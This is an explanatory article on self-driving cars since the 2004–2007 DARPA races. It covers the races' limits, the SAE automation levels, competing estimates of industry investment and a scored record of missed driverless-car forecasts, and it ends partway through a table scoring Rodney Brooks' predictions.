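# Self-driving cars since the DARPA challenges: the money spent, the dates missed, and what they show about speeding up hard AI problems

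## What did the DARPA races prove, and what counts as a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by a computer. The computer uses sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to determine where the car is and what surrounds it, and it controls the steering, brakes and throttle. In the 1990s, research groups in Germany and the United States had cars that steered themselves along motorways, with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. The present industry grew out of three races held between 2004 and 2007 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Companies have since spent tens of billions of dollars on the problem, and many promised driverless cars by about 2020. Robotaxis, which are cars meant to carry paying passengers without a driver, now run in some cities with nobody at the wheel, but they came later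 than promised, in limited areas and at a loss.

### The three races

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues write in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2008) that the consensus was that existing research programmes would not meet that target. DARPA therefore offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave desert in under ten hours with nobody aboard. Fifteen vehicles tried on 13 March 2004. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it missed a switchback by six inches and ran its outside tyres over the edge of the road, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. The rest did worse, and DARPA (2006) told Congress that one crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when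 it met some sagebrush, and some never moved.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over a different desert route of 132 miles. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 started and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun, won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes, at an average of 19.1 mph. Three more vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a huge truck named TerraMax, sat in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day. Only nineteen months after the first race, all but one of the vehicles got further than the best had in 2004. But the median vehicle stopped after 26 miles, according to DARPA's results.

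The cars did not have to choose a route, because two hours before the start each team received a computer file with 2,935 points along the course, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit for each stretch. They had to find drivable ground inside the corridor and avoid stationary obstacles, since officials paused a slower robot whenever a faster one needed to pass. Stanley met one other robot all day. However, on the narrow mountain pass near the finish, the satellite coordinates matched the real road so badly that a car following them blindly would probably have failed, according to the paper *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006).

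The Stanford team also tracked how far Stanley drove between "catastrophic failures," which it counted whenever a human in the test car had to intervene. The distance was about 1 mile in December 2004 and about 20 miles in July 2005, and there were no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying round. This record matters more for what came later than the winning time does, because people who had watched a car improve that much in under a year had some reason to expect the rest of the problem to go quickly.

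The third race, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, put the robots among other traffic. DARPA laid out a mock city on a closed air force base in Victorville, California, and added about 50 cars with human drivers. The robots had to obey California's traffic rules, merge, park, and take turns at four-way stops. Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 reached the final and 6 completed the course of about 53 miles. Three of the six needed no human intervention, and the other three needed minor help. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors, won in 4 hours 10 minutes. It averaged only 14 mph, partly because of the speed limits on the course.

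### What the races left out

All five of the cars that failed in 2007 went out during the first of the day's three missions. A Volkswagen from Karlsruhe froze at the entrance to a traffic circle, and a Ford pickup from a team led by Honeywell froze at an intersection. The organisers removed TerraMax, which had raced before, after it headed for the wall of the old base shop. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* lists that episode among the day's highlights, along with robot traffic jams. The University of Central Florida's car turned into a driveway and parked in front of a house, which was not part of the mission, although RoadTrip America thought it cautious and reasonable behaviour. The fifth car, from Braunschweig, retired after a collision with another robot.

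Stopping when in doubt is only a partial answer, because a car that freezes on a city street blocks a junction, perhaps with an ambulance behind it, while on an airbase it only loses a race. Boss itself nearly got stuck. Its software misjudged the angle of an oncoming robot and swerved towards a concrete barrier, and then DARPA happened to pause the whole course. When the race resumed, the planner could find no safe way out. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position shifted by some two centimetres and the planner found a path.

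The course was also easier than a real city because, as Urmson and colleagues note, it had no pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather or dense traffic. Boss's software had no category for pedestrians. It treated an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or parking lot, and as something else otherwise. The cars did not have to drive in the dark either. Boss finished at 1:43 p.m., by DARPA's timeline, and in 2005 the agency stopped TerraMax at sunset to protect the crew following it. Thrun, whose Stanford team came second in 2007, later wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* that both competitions were "far simpler than everyday driving". None of the races tested roadworks, moved lanes or new roads, and Thrun judged the cars still far too unreliable for practical use.

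The largest omission was that teams did not have to show a crash rate. Thrun put the American toll at nearly 6 million accidents and 42,000 deaths a year. Americans were then driving about 3 trillion miles a year, so there was roughly one accident every 500,000 miles and one death every 70 million. The six finishers of 2007 drove only about 320 miles in total. Urmson and colleagues counted one collision between vehicles in the whole event, at very low speed and without damage.

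Stanley's clean run of 418 miles shows little more. If a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. So at the usual 95% confidence, a clean run of 418 miles is still compatible with a failure every 140 miles. That figure is not directly comparable with the 500,000 miles from the accident statistics, because an intervention is not a crash and many small bumps never reach those statistics. But 500,000 is more than three thousand times 140, and no one-day race could have closed that gap.

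The Boss team knew this. They had tested their car against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, from stopping correctly at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection, and had driven it more than 3,000 km (about 1,900 miles) under computer control. They still called validating urban driving systems an unsolved problem. They wrote that it was too easy to build a car that passes the listed tests but cannot cope with a varied world. They also tested the car with some unscripted driving among ordinary traffic, but said this could not guarantee a correct system either.

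DARPA presents the 2007 race as proof that autonomous urban driving was possible. That seems fair, if "possible" means that software could deal with other moving cars for several hours on streets that the organisers had prepared. This was an advance on 2005, when Stanley could not drive in traffic. The race was not designed to measure how often such software would fail in a real city.

### From the races to Google

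The races produced a generation of engineers who had built self-driving cars and wanted to continue. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Thrun and hired from both of the leading teams, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon and Mike Montemerlo of Stanford. It also hired Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a riderless motorcycle in the desert races. By October 2010, when Google made the project public, its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on ordinary roads, with an employee at the wheel. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. By then, veterans of the races were moving to other companies. Three members of the Boss team co-founded companies: Urmson, with his teammate Drew Bagnell, co-founded Aurora, Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, and Dave Ferguson, who had worked on Boss's motion planning, co-founded Nuro. Levandowski co-founded the truck company Otto, which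 Uber bought. Kyle Vogt, who had taken part in the 2004 race as a student, co-founded Cruise, which General Motors bought. When several of these companies later announced similar dates, their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it looked, because so many of the people involved had learned the problem in the same races.

### What "self-driving" can mean

Much of the later confusion about dates comes from the term "self-driving." In 2014, SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, published a scale that most companies and regulators now use. It sorts systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving they leave to a human.

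- Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and stay responsible the whole time. (At Level 1 it does only one of the two.)
- At Level 3 the system drives itself in some conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the system drives itself within set limits of place and conditions. If something goes wrong inside those limits, it has to bring the car to a safe state without counting on a person.
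- Level 5 is the same without the limits: the car drives itself wherever a human could.

A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for. That domain can be small or large, so Level 4 can include both a shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city at night. Boss would have qualified as a Level 4 prototype in 2007, with one closed airbase in good weather as its operating domain. Most of the work since then has gone into making the domain bigger and the failures inside it rarer, neither of which changes the level.

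SAE levels also do not specify who is in the car. They describe what the designers intend a system to do, so a company can truthfully call a prototype Level 4 while a safety driver sits in it. A safety driver is an employee who supervises the car and can stop it or take over. Stanley and Boss both kept their ordinary controls so that a safety driver could do this during testing. Driverless operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", is a stricter term that means driving on public roads with no human in the car who supervises or can take over. The DARPA races do not count as driverless operation, although the cars were empty, because the roads were closed and DARPA's staff could stop any vehicle by radio.

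For the 2007 race, DARPA defined an autonomous vehicle as one with no human driver and no remote control. Today's driverless services do use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise or help a car when it is unsure or stuck. Urmson and colleagues recommended something similar straight after the race. They estimated that Boss might have asked for help three times in its four hours and finished about 15 minutes sooner. That would have been about one request every 18 miles, on easy streets. They also noted that a car that asks too often loses the benefit of driving itself.

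With these terms in place, it is possible to separate four events that forecasts about "self-driving cars" often run together.

1. A demonstration. A car completes a route once, or a few times, in conditions that its builders or the organisers have chosen. Bad runs beforehand do not matter. Boss's win was an event of this kind.
2. A driverless public service in one area. Anyone can book a ride, and the cars run day after day with no safety driver. The operator still picks the streets, can map them in advance and can suspend the service in a storm, but the cars now have to be safe over millions of miles. Waymo opened such a service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost thirteen years after Boss's win.
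3. A profitable service in many cities. Fares have to cover the cars, sensors, depots, cleaning and remote staff, and moving to a new city has to cost less than it brings in. A company can have excellent software and still not get here.
4. A car that drives itself anywhere. This is Level 5, and there is no operator to leave out the difficult streets or call off the service when it snows.

The order is not fixed. A profitable taxi business does not need a car that can drive anywhere, and a company that built such a car could sell it to private owners without ever running a taxi. But whether a forecast was right depends on which of these it meant. The forecast "self-driving cars will be here by 2020" had already come true in 2007 if it meant a demonstration. If it meant a driverless public service in one area, it came true with less than three months to spare. It was wrong if it meant a profitable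 service in many cities or a car that drives itself anywhere.

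## How much money has gone into self-driving cars?

Published totals run from $16 billion to $231 billion. They differ so widely mainly because people have counted different things.

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) explains that company accounts have no separate line for self-driving research, that many of the companies are private, and that competitors have reasons to hide their costs from each other. Any total therefore has to come from announced deals, estimates of development spending, or operating losses.

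Deal prices are the easiest figures to find, but the money may not fund any new work. When a larger company buys a start-up outright, most of the price goes to the previous owners, whereas a start-up that sells new shares to investors can spend the money on engineers. Development spending is closer to what most people want to know, but companies rarely publish it. Listed companies do report operating losses (costs minus revenue), though usually for a whole division. Alphabet, the parent of Google and Waymo, reports a single loss for "Other Bets", a division that combines Waymo with an internet service and other ventures. Other Bets has lost more than $30 billion since 2016, according to the newsletter ARPU, and Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share.

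These measures also overlap. If an investor puts a billion dollars into a start-up, that billion counts as a deal, then as development spending, then as part of the start-up's losses, so adding the three together would count it three times.

Carmakers' spending on driverless cars is hard to isolate because the same engineers, cameras and chips can also serve driver assistance, which carmakers can sell today. McKinsey's *Mobility's future*, with data to late 2020, put carmakers' in-house spending on new technology since 2014 at more than $200 billion, about 80% of it on electric vehicles. That leaves roughly $40 billion for everything else, including driver assistance, internet connections for cars and driverless research.

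### What the estimates count

Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the consultancy McKinsey added up deals. McKinsey's latest total is in *The road ahead for mobility investment* (2025). AEye, which makes lidar sensors, totalled funding from a start-up database. Leasing Options, a British car-rental firm, tallied corporate investors, and the results appeared in The Next Web's *Guess who’s the biggest investor in self-driving tech* (2021). Amir Efrati of the technology news site The Information estimated spending instead, in *Money Pit* (2020), as did Bloomberg, in a report that InsideHook summarised.

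| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | at least $16 billion | to early 2020 | Development of fully self-driving cars by 30 companies |
| AEye | $37 billion | to May 2019 | Funding for self-driving technology |
| Leasing Options, in The Next Web | $44 billion | 2014 to 2021 | Investments and acquisitions by large corporations |
| Bloomberg, in InsideHook | at least $75 billion | to the date of the report | Carmakers' spending on developing driverless vehicles |
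| Brookings | almost $80 billion | August 2014 to June 2017 | More than 160 announced deals |
| Bloomberg, crediting McKinsey | about $100 billion | to 2022 | Probably investment in companies, including chip makers |
| McKinsey | $231 billion | 2010 to 2024 | Disclosed investment in companies, including chip makers and driver assistance |

More than half of the Brookings total came from a single deal that never closed. In October 2016 the chip company Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, the largest supplier of chips to carmakers. *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (Ausick, 2017) lists the price as $47 billion, which includes NXP's debt, while Fox Business' *Intel Deepens Self-Driving Investment as Competition Grows* gives $39 billion. Qualcomm called off the purchase in July 2018 and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee (Qualcomm, 2018). Without NXP, the Brookings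 total, which was compiled before the deal collapsed, falls to about $33 billion.

The next largest deal was Intel's purchase of Mobileye, an Israeli company that made camera systems for driver assistance, for $15.3 billion in March 2017. The Brookings figure includes the full price, although the money went to Mobileye's shareholders. The Information's figure, by contrast, includes only what companies spent on developing fully self-driving cars. Seven of them (Waymo, Cruise, Uber, Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota) accounted for about 85% of the $16 billion, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the other 23. Even if Mobileye was one of those 23, its spending made up only part of that $2.4 billion.

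Without NXP and Mobileye, the remaining deals in the Brookings count come to about $18 billion. Some of those deals are only loosely related to self-driving. Ausick's list includes the $3 billion that three German carmakers paid for the mapping company HERE, and Apple's $1 billion stake in Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Leasing Options' tally has the same weakness. It ranks Samsung first for its $8 billion purchase of Harman, which makes car audio and infotainment systems.

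Even the price of a well-known deal can be uncertain. Most lists say General Motors bought Cruise for $1 billion in 2016, but Efrati's *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride* says GM paid $581 million. A 2020 news article archived by News Sniffer probably explains the difference. It describes the price as roughly $1 billion "including performance incentives".

### Where the $100 billion came from

Bloomberg, citing McKinsey, wrote in 2022 that investors had put about $100 billion into self-driving cars. The most likely source is *Mobility's future*, but it gives no such total for self-driving cars, so someone must have calculated the number or taken it from a different count.

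McKinsey found that investors had put $206 billion into self-driving technology and "smart mobility" combined since 2010. Ride-hailing companies had received $83 billion of this, a little over 80% of all smart mobility investment, which implies about $100 billion for smart mobility and a little over $100 billion for self-driving technology. Of the self-driving money, $51 billion had gone to semiconductor companies and $36 billion to makers of driver-assistance parts. That left only about $15 billion to $36 billion for everything else, including the software that drives the car, depending on how much smart mobility there was besides ride-hailing.

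Bloomberg may instead have meant another McKinsey figure, the more than $100 billion raised by companies developing 17 underlying technologies. That figure is an even worse measure of spending on driverless cars, since it includes $21 billion for lithium-ion batteries. In either case, the $100 billion is what investors put into a broad set of companies, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the cost of developing driverless cars.

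McKinsey's newer total of $231 billion has the same problem. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood* (2025) attributes much of the recent growth to deals with chip companies, such as the $5 billion stock-market listing of Arm, whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones.

### How spending rose, fell and rose again

Self-driving car research had little funding until 2009. DARPA's prizes totaled a few million dollars over three races, and teams got much of their other funding from universities and sponsors.

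Google then spent $1.1 billion between 2009 and the end of 2015, or about $160 million a year. It had never published this figure, which came out by accident in 2017 during Waymo's trade secrets lawsuit against Uber. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* recounts that Waymo's lawyers had blacked out every dollar amount in the testimony of one of its financial analysts, except one in a question from Uber's lawyer. Waymo wanted the court to base damages on the cost of the whole programme, so it had no reason to choose a low number. Still, this is firmer evidence than most of the totals above, because the analyst described the figure under oath as the programme's full cost since it began.

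In 2016 and early 2017, other companies committed similar sums to new start-ups. Uber agreed to pay about $680 million for Otto, a six-month-old truck company, and Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, which was even younger. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Google's seven years of work looked "almost a bargain" by comparison. Waymo was also spending faster by then. The Information put its spending at $3.5 billion by early 2020. If that figure covers the whole life of the project, Waymo spent about $2.4 billion in the four years after 2015, or roughly $600 million a year.

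By McKinsey's count, investment in self-driving peaked in 2017, fell sharply and began to recover only in mid-2019. Brookings was badly wrong to expect investment in 2018 alone to be well above the $80 billion invested over the previous three years. Investment in all new car technology, including electric vehicles, was $51 billion in 2019. The surge from 2016 to 2021 came in two waves. The later one included Volkswagen's $2.6 billion investment in Argo and Amazon's $1.3 billion purchase of the robotaxi company Zoox. Waymo also took outside money for the first time, raising $2.25 billion in March 2020 and $750 million that May, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

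After 2021 capital became scarcer, and several large programmes closed, including Argo in 2022. Philipp Kampshoff, a McKinsey partner quoted in All About Industries, says strong growth returned in 2024. Investment in robotics as a whole followed a similar pattern. Using figures from the investment firm F-Prime Capital, Faisal (2026) reports in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* that it fell from $13 billion in 2022 to $8.5 billion in 2023, then rose to $19.9 billion in 2024 and $22.1 billion in 2025. It is unclear how much of this went to self-driving cars.

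Some companies kept raising money throughout the retreat. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, the same week that the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide listed its shares in New York. Waymo raised another $21 billion within two years and has still not listed its own shares, although an analyst quoted in Fortune (2024) thought the $5.6 billion would probably last until it listed.

Most of that came in February 2026, when Waymo announced a $16 billion round that valued it at $126 billion, including the new money. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) names three outside firms, Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, as leaders of the round. But Alphabet was to supply $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If so, outsiders contributed about $3 billion, and the round is weaker evidence of their enthusiasm than its size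 suggests. Still, one company raised as much in one round as The Information had counted for 30 companies up to 2020.

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time, in a $5 billion loan led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin, which compensates the lenders for risk, costs Waymo about $260 million a year on the full amount.

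Money has also returned to smaller companies. In *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro*, Vimal (2026) reports that Uber, which sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, has committed close to $500 million to Nuro, part of it only if Nuro reaches agreed milestones.

### What the money bought

Most of the money spent up to 2020 paid for people's time. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, which summarises The Information's findings, lists the main costs as engineers' salaries, road tests, map data and the staff who monitored the tests. Apple's team had 1,400 people at its peak. A test car with its sensors and computers cost between $250,000 and $500,000. Waymo had at most 600 of them, so its whole fleet would have cost $150 million to $300 million, less than a tenth of the $3.5 billion it had spent. The average self-driving start-up spent $1.6 million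 a month, four times as much as start-ups in financial technology or health care, according to PitchBook data in the article that News Sniffer archived.

Investors also funded parts suppliers. McKinsey counted about $23 billion invested by 2020 in companies working on radar and cameras, but only about $1.4 billion in lidar. The difference is another sign that much of this money was for driver assistance, since radar and cameras are common in ordinary cars, while lidar was used mainly in driverless projects.

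Recent money is also paying to run and expand a taxi service. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, and a service of that size needs depots, cleaning, charging and remote assistance as well as engineers. Waymo plans to use part of its loan to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Computing is a growing expense too, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, gave rising AI costs as one reason for the loan. The $21 billion should therefore not all be counted as research, since a taxi company would have to buy cars even if its software were finished.

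### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate for the money spent on driverless cars up to December 2026 is between $40 billion and $150 billion.

The low estimate starts from The Information's figure of $16 billion. Adding what Waymo raised in 2020 and 2024 brings it to about $25 billion. The other 29 companies had spent about $12.5 billion by early 2020, and if the rest of the industry has spent only that much again in the almost seven years since, the total is about $37 billion. Alphabet's Other Bets segment, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), so Waymo's spending from its 2026 funds should take the total past $40 billion.

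A high estimate can start from McKinsey's $231 billion, minus chips and driver assistance. Those made up at least 70% of the self-driving total in 2020, and if that share still held in 2024, at most about $70 billion remains. Adding the whole $40 billion that carmakers spent in-house on things other than electric vehicles, and the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026, gives about $130 billion. Another $20 billion for Alphabet's own funding of Waymo and carmakers' work after 2020 brings the estimate to about $150 billion. This is probably too high, because much of the carmakers' $40 billion had nothing to do with driverless cars, and Waymo has not yet spent all it raised.

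Both ends of the range rest on rough assumptions, and neither is adjusted for inflation. The Information left out Tesla, whose spending is hard to classify because it develops driver assistance and driverless software together. Chinese spending is a larger gap. Brookings searched only English-language sources, and McKinsey's count of $251 billion invested in China since 2010 includes electric cars, batteries and ride-hailing. A proper count of Chinese spending would probably raise the low end more than the high end, which already includes Chinese companies' disclosed deals.

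## What dates were promised, and by how much were they missed?

Most well-known forecasts had driverless cars arriving on the road between 2017 and 2021. The table lists twelve forecasts made from 2012 to 2019. Slip is the time from the date forecast for an event to the date it happened, or to 5 December 2026 if it has not happened yet. Where the speaker named only a year, slip is counted from the end of that year, which gives the smallest slip.

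| Speaker | Date made | Date given | Event | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | by September 2017 | The public can try a self-driving car | 3 years |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | August 2013 | 2020 | Several models ready with "Autonomous Drive" | About 6 years so far, if he meant driverless operation |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | about September 2019 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | About 7 years so far, if that takes a driverless car people can buy |
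| Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | September 2015 | September 2025 | Driverless cars in use everywhere in the world | Over 1 year so far |
| Baidu | December 2015 | December 2018 | The public can ride in driverless cars | 3 years 8 months |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | 2021 | High-volume Level 4 cars in a ride service | About 5 years so far, and Ford has given up |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | September 2021 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | Over 5 years so far |
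| Baidu | September 2016 | September 2019 | A commercial driverless car | Almost 3 years |
| Dan Ammann, General Motors | November 2017 | 2019 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 3 to 4 years for small fleets; never at large scale |
| Robin Li, Baidu | March 2018 | March 2021 to March 2023 | Driverless cars on Chinese roads | None |
| Waymo | March 2018 | 2022 | Enough cars for up to a million trips a day | About 4 years so far |
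| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | 2020 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | About 6 years so far |

Only Li's forecast came true on time. Four of the other promised events happened roughly three to four years late, and seven have not happened. The four late ones were all taxi services in one or a few areas, and they took 1.6 to 2.9 times as long as promised. Brin's, for example, took eight years instead of five. The seven open forecasts were for much bigger changes, such as a car that replaces a driving licence or provides most of a national company's rides. Six of them are already about four or more years late.

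People remember some of these forecasts because they failed, so the table may exaggerate how bad forecasting was. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, has tracked a less selective sample, a list of executives' predictions that he copied from a web page in March 2017. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, found that 12 of the 21 predictions had passed their dates without coming true. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts 20 predictions and finds that none of the 18 that were due had come true, even late. He does not call a car driverless if remote staff can help it, so a more lenient judge would probably say that some of the 18 did come true late.

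### The statements behind the table

On the day California's governor came to Google to sign a bill on testing driverless cars, Google co-founder Brin said people could count on one hand the years until they could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). Urmson stated a goal more than a forecast. He told the TED conference that his son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen, as BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) reported. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated this as his motivation. But when reporters asked that October when people could buy such a car, he answered with the same goal, and Fortune (2015) took it to mean four years.

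Foxx gave his ten-year forecast in an interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which Driverless Future's *US Secretary of Transportation* summarised. Of the forecasts not yet met, his has slipped the least, but only because he allowed the most time. His target, "everywhere in the world", is also the hardest in the table, so the slip could still grow by many years.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, repeatedly said its driverless cars were about three years away. Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015) reported the first forecast. Fortune (2016) reported that nine months later a Baidu executive again said three years, this time for a commercial product, and five for mass production. In March 2018 Li, Baidu's founder, said three to five years. Baidu began selling rides with nobody else in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, so the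 third forecast was right.

Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, published his forecast in an essay (Zimmer, *Lyft Co-Founder*). He also predicted that private car ownership would end because driverless rides would be cheaper (Krisher 2016, *Exec*). Lyft's slides added a target of one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. In February 2026, Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 21 million a year, which is about 2% of Lyft's target.

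General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). By April 2019 its chief executive, Mary Barra, would no longer repeat the date. *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (White, 2019) reported that in July Ammann, by then head of GM's subsidiary Cruise, dropped the date because the cars needed more testing, and gave no new one. Cruise later carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco and a few other cities, until GM suspended the service in late 2023.

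In March 2018, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, and that they could provide a million trips a day. Each car would have needed to make 50 trips a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time for charging. Waymo's target for the end of 2026 is a million trips a week, a seventh of the rate it gave in 2018. Brooks notes that Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 and was building 2,000 more, which together make about a sixth of the number it originally planned to buy. If Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, as it now plans, it will be five years late.

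### Was 2020 nearly right?

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, later than the dates of 2017 to 2019 given by the people in the table who forecast a first public service. Those who gave 2020 or 2021 were promising more than a first service. Ghosn promised several car models, Ford a high-volume vehicle, Musk a million robotaxis, and Zimmer that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides. Waymo's launch therefore doesn't show that the forecasts for 2020 were nearly right.

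The service was also tiny. According to Brooks, Waymo's aim for the end of 2020 was 100 rides a week, in suburbs about as easy to drive in as any. He refused to count the service as driverless because Waymo still had remote overseers and would not say whether each one watched more than one car. This objection is too strict. The engineers who won the 2007 DARPA race recommended remote help in 2008, so it was not a later excuse for a failed promise. But if every car did need its own overseer, Waymo would have saved nothing on labour, and forecasts like Zimmer's promised cheap rides.

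Covid does not explain all the misses. In March 2020 Waymo, Cruise, Argo and others suspended tests and services that needed a human driver, according to IEEE Spectrum, but GM had abandoned its 2019 date eight months earlier. Brooks rejects Covid as an excuse because forecasters are supposed to allow for unexpected trouble, including pandemics.

Still, a 2015 prediction that a small driverless taxi service would exist somewhere by the end of 2020 would have been right, though most car executives at the time would have disagreed with it.

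### Musk's record

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made at least 37 dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026. Tesla missed 28 of them outright, partly met four and met two. The other three run to the end of 2026.

The next table shows how far ahead the promised date usually was. When Musk named only a year, the count runs to the end of that year.

| Period | Forecasts | Median distance to the promised date |
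|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 9 | 24 months |
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 13 months |
| 2020–2023 | 8 | 6 months |
| 2024–January 2026 | 13 | 8 months |

The median distance between a forecast and the date it promised is 11 months for the whole series. If Musk had kept to one date, the distance would have fallen by 12 months every year. Instead, it fell by only 18 months in the almost seven years between the typical forecast of the first period (October 2015) and that of the third (mid-2022). So for each year that passed, the promised date moved about nine months later. Since 2023 the distance has stopped shrinking. These figures are rough because the forecasts are not all about the same event. Some concern a car in which the owner can sleep, others a single drive across the country or a factory start.

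Musk's most cautious forecast was one of his earliest. In October 2014 he thought that people would be able to sleep in a Tesla on the way to their destination by 2023. In October 2015, the month Tesla released its Autopilot driver assistance for motorways, he expected full autonomy in about three years. That December he expected it in about two, which moved his date from 2023 to about 2017 in 14 months.

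Tesla missed all three of the dates Musk gave for a coast-to-coast drive, a small example of the pattern. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. In April 2017 he still expected the drive to happen that November or December. In February 2018 he said it would happen in three months, or six at most.

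The forecasts he met were for events at most a few months away that Tesla largely controlled. In June 2025 a car drove itself from the factory to a customer's home a day before the date he had named. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, began in April 2026 as he had said in January, though very slowly. The robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, opened on time in June 2025, but with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, so it only partly met his promise of unsupervised driving.

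In January 2026, Musk expected fully autonomous Teslas to be operating in a quarter to a half of the United States, including dozens of major cities, by the end of the year if regulators agreed. With less than four weeks left in the year, Tesla still covers less ground than Waymo, which operates in only eight states (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

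On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised Teslas would work "everywhere on Earth next year". He was much more careful minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. In February 2019 he had said he was certain that a Tesla would find its owner in a car park and drive the whole trip without help that year, and it did not. His record does not support 99% confidence. It is also unclear what would count as a miss, because a car can "work" in a country whose regulators do not allow it to drive.

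### Forecasts that did better

Some of the better forecasts came from the car industry. In October 2015, when Urmson was talking about four years, Fortune reported that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. They were right about cars that people can buy. Executives at a Frankfurt motor show expected that cars would handle most of the driving by the end of the decade and that robot taxis were probably more than ten years off, according to a New York Times article cited by Deadline Detroit. They were roughly right about driver assistance and too pessimistic about taxis.

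China's industry minister, Miao Wei, disagreed with Li in 2018 and said eight to ten years, which means 2026 to 2028. Free Malaysia Today's *China to see driverless cars in ‘3-5 years’, Baidu says* (2018) gives security as his reason. Miao's forecast looks better for when driverless cars become common in China, but Li was right about when they would first carry paying passengers, which happened at least three years before Miao's dates.

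Brooks tried to do better than the industry by publishing dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) explained that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He used three labels: "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means the event will not happen before 2028, "BY 2031" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, when he would be 95.

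The labels matter because a NET prediction is easy to get right. It is correct if the event happens in the named year, fifty years later or never. Only a BY prediction can be wrong because the event comes too late, and Brooks made just one among the 18 predictions in his table on cars. He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks admits that this prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

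Four of the 18 are about the spread of robotaxis in general and can already be scored. The last column counts cars with remote assistance as driverless.

| Event | No earlier than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Too pessimistic by a few months, if Waymo's Phoenix suburbs count |
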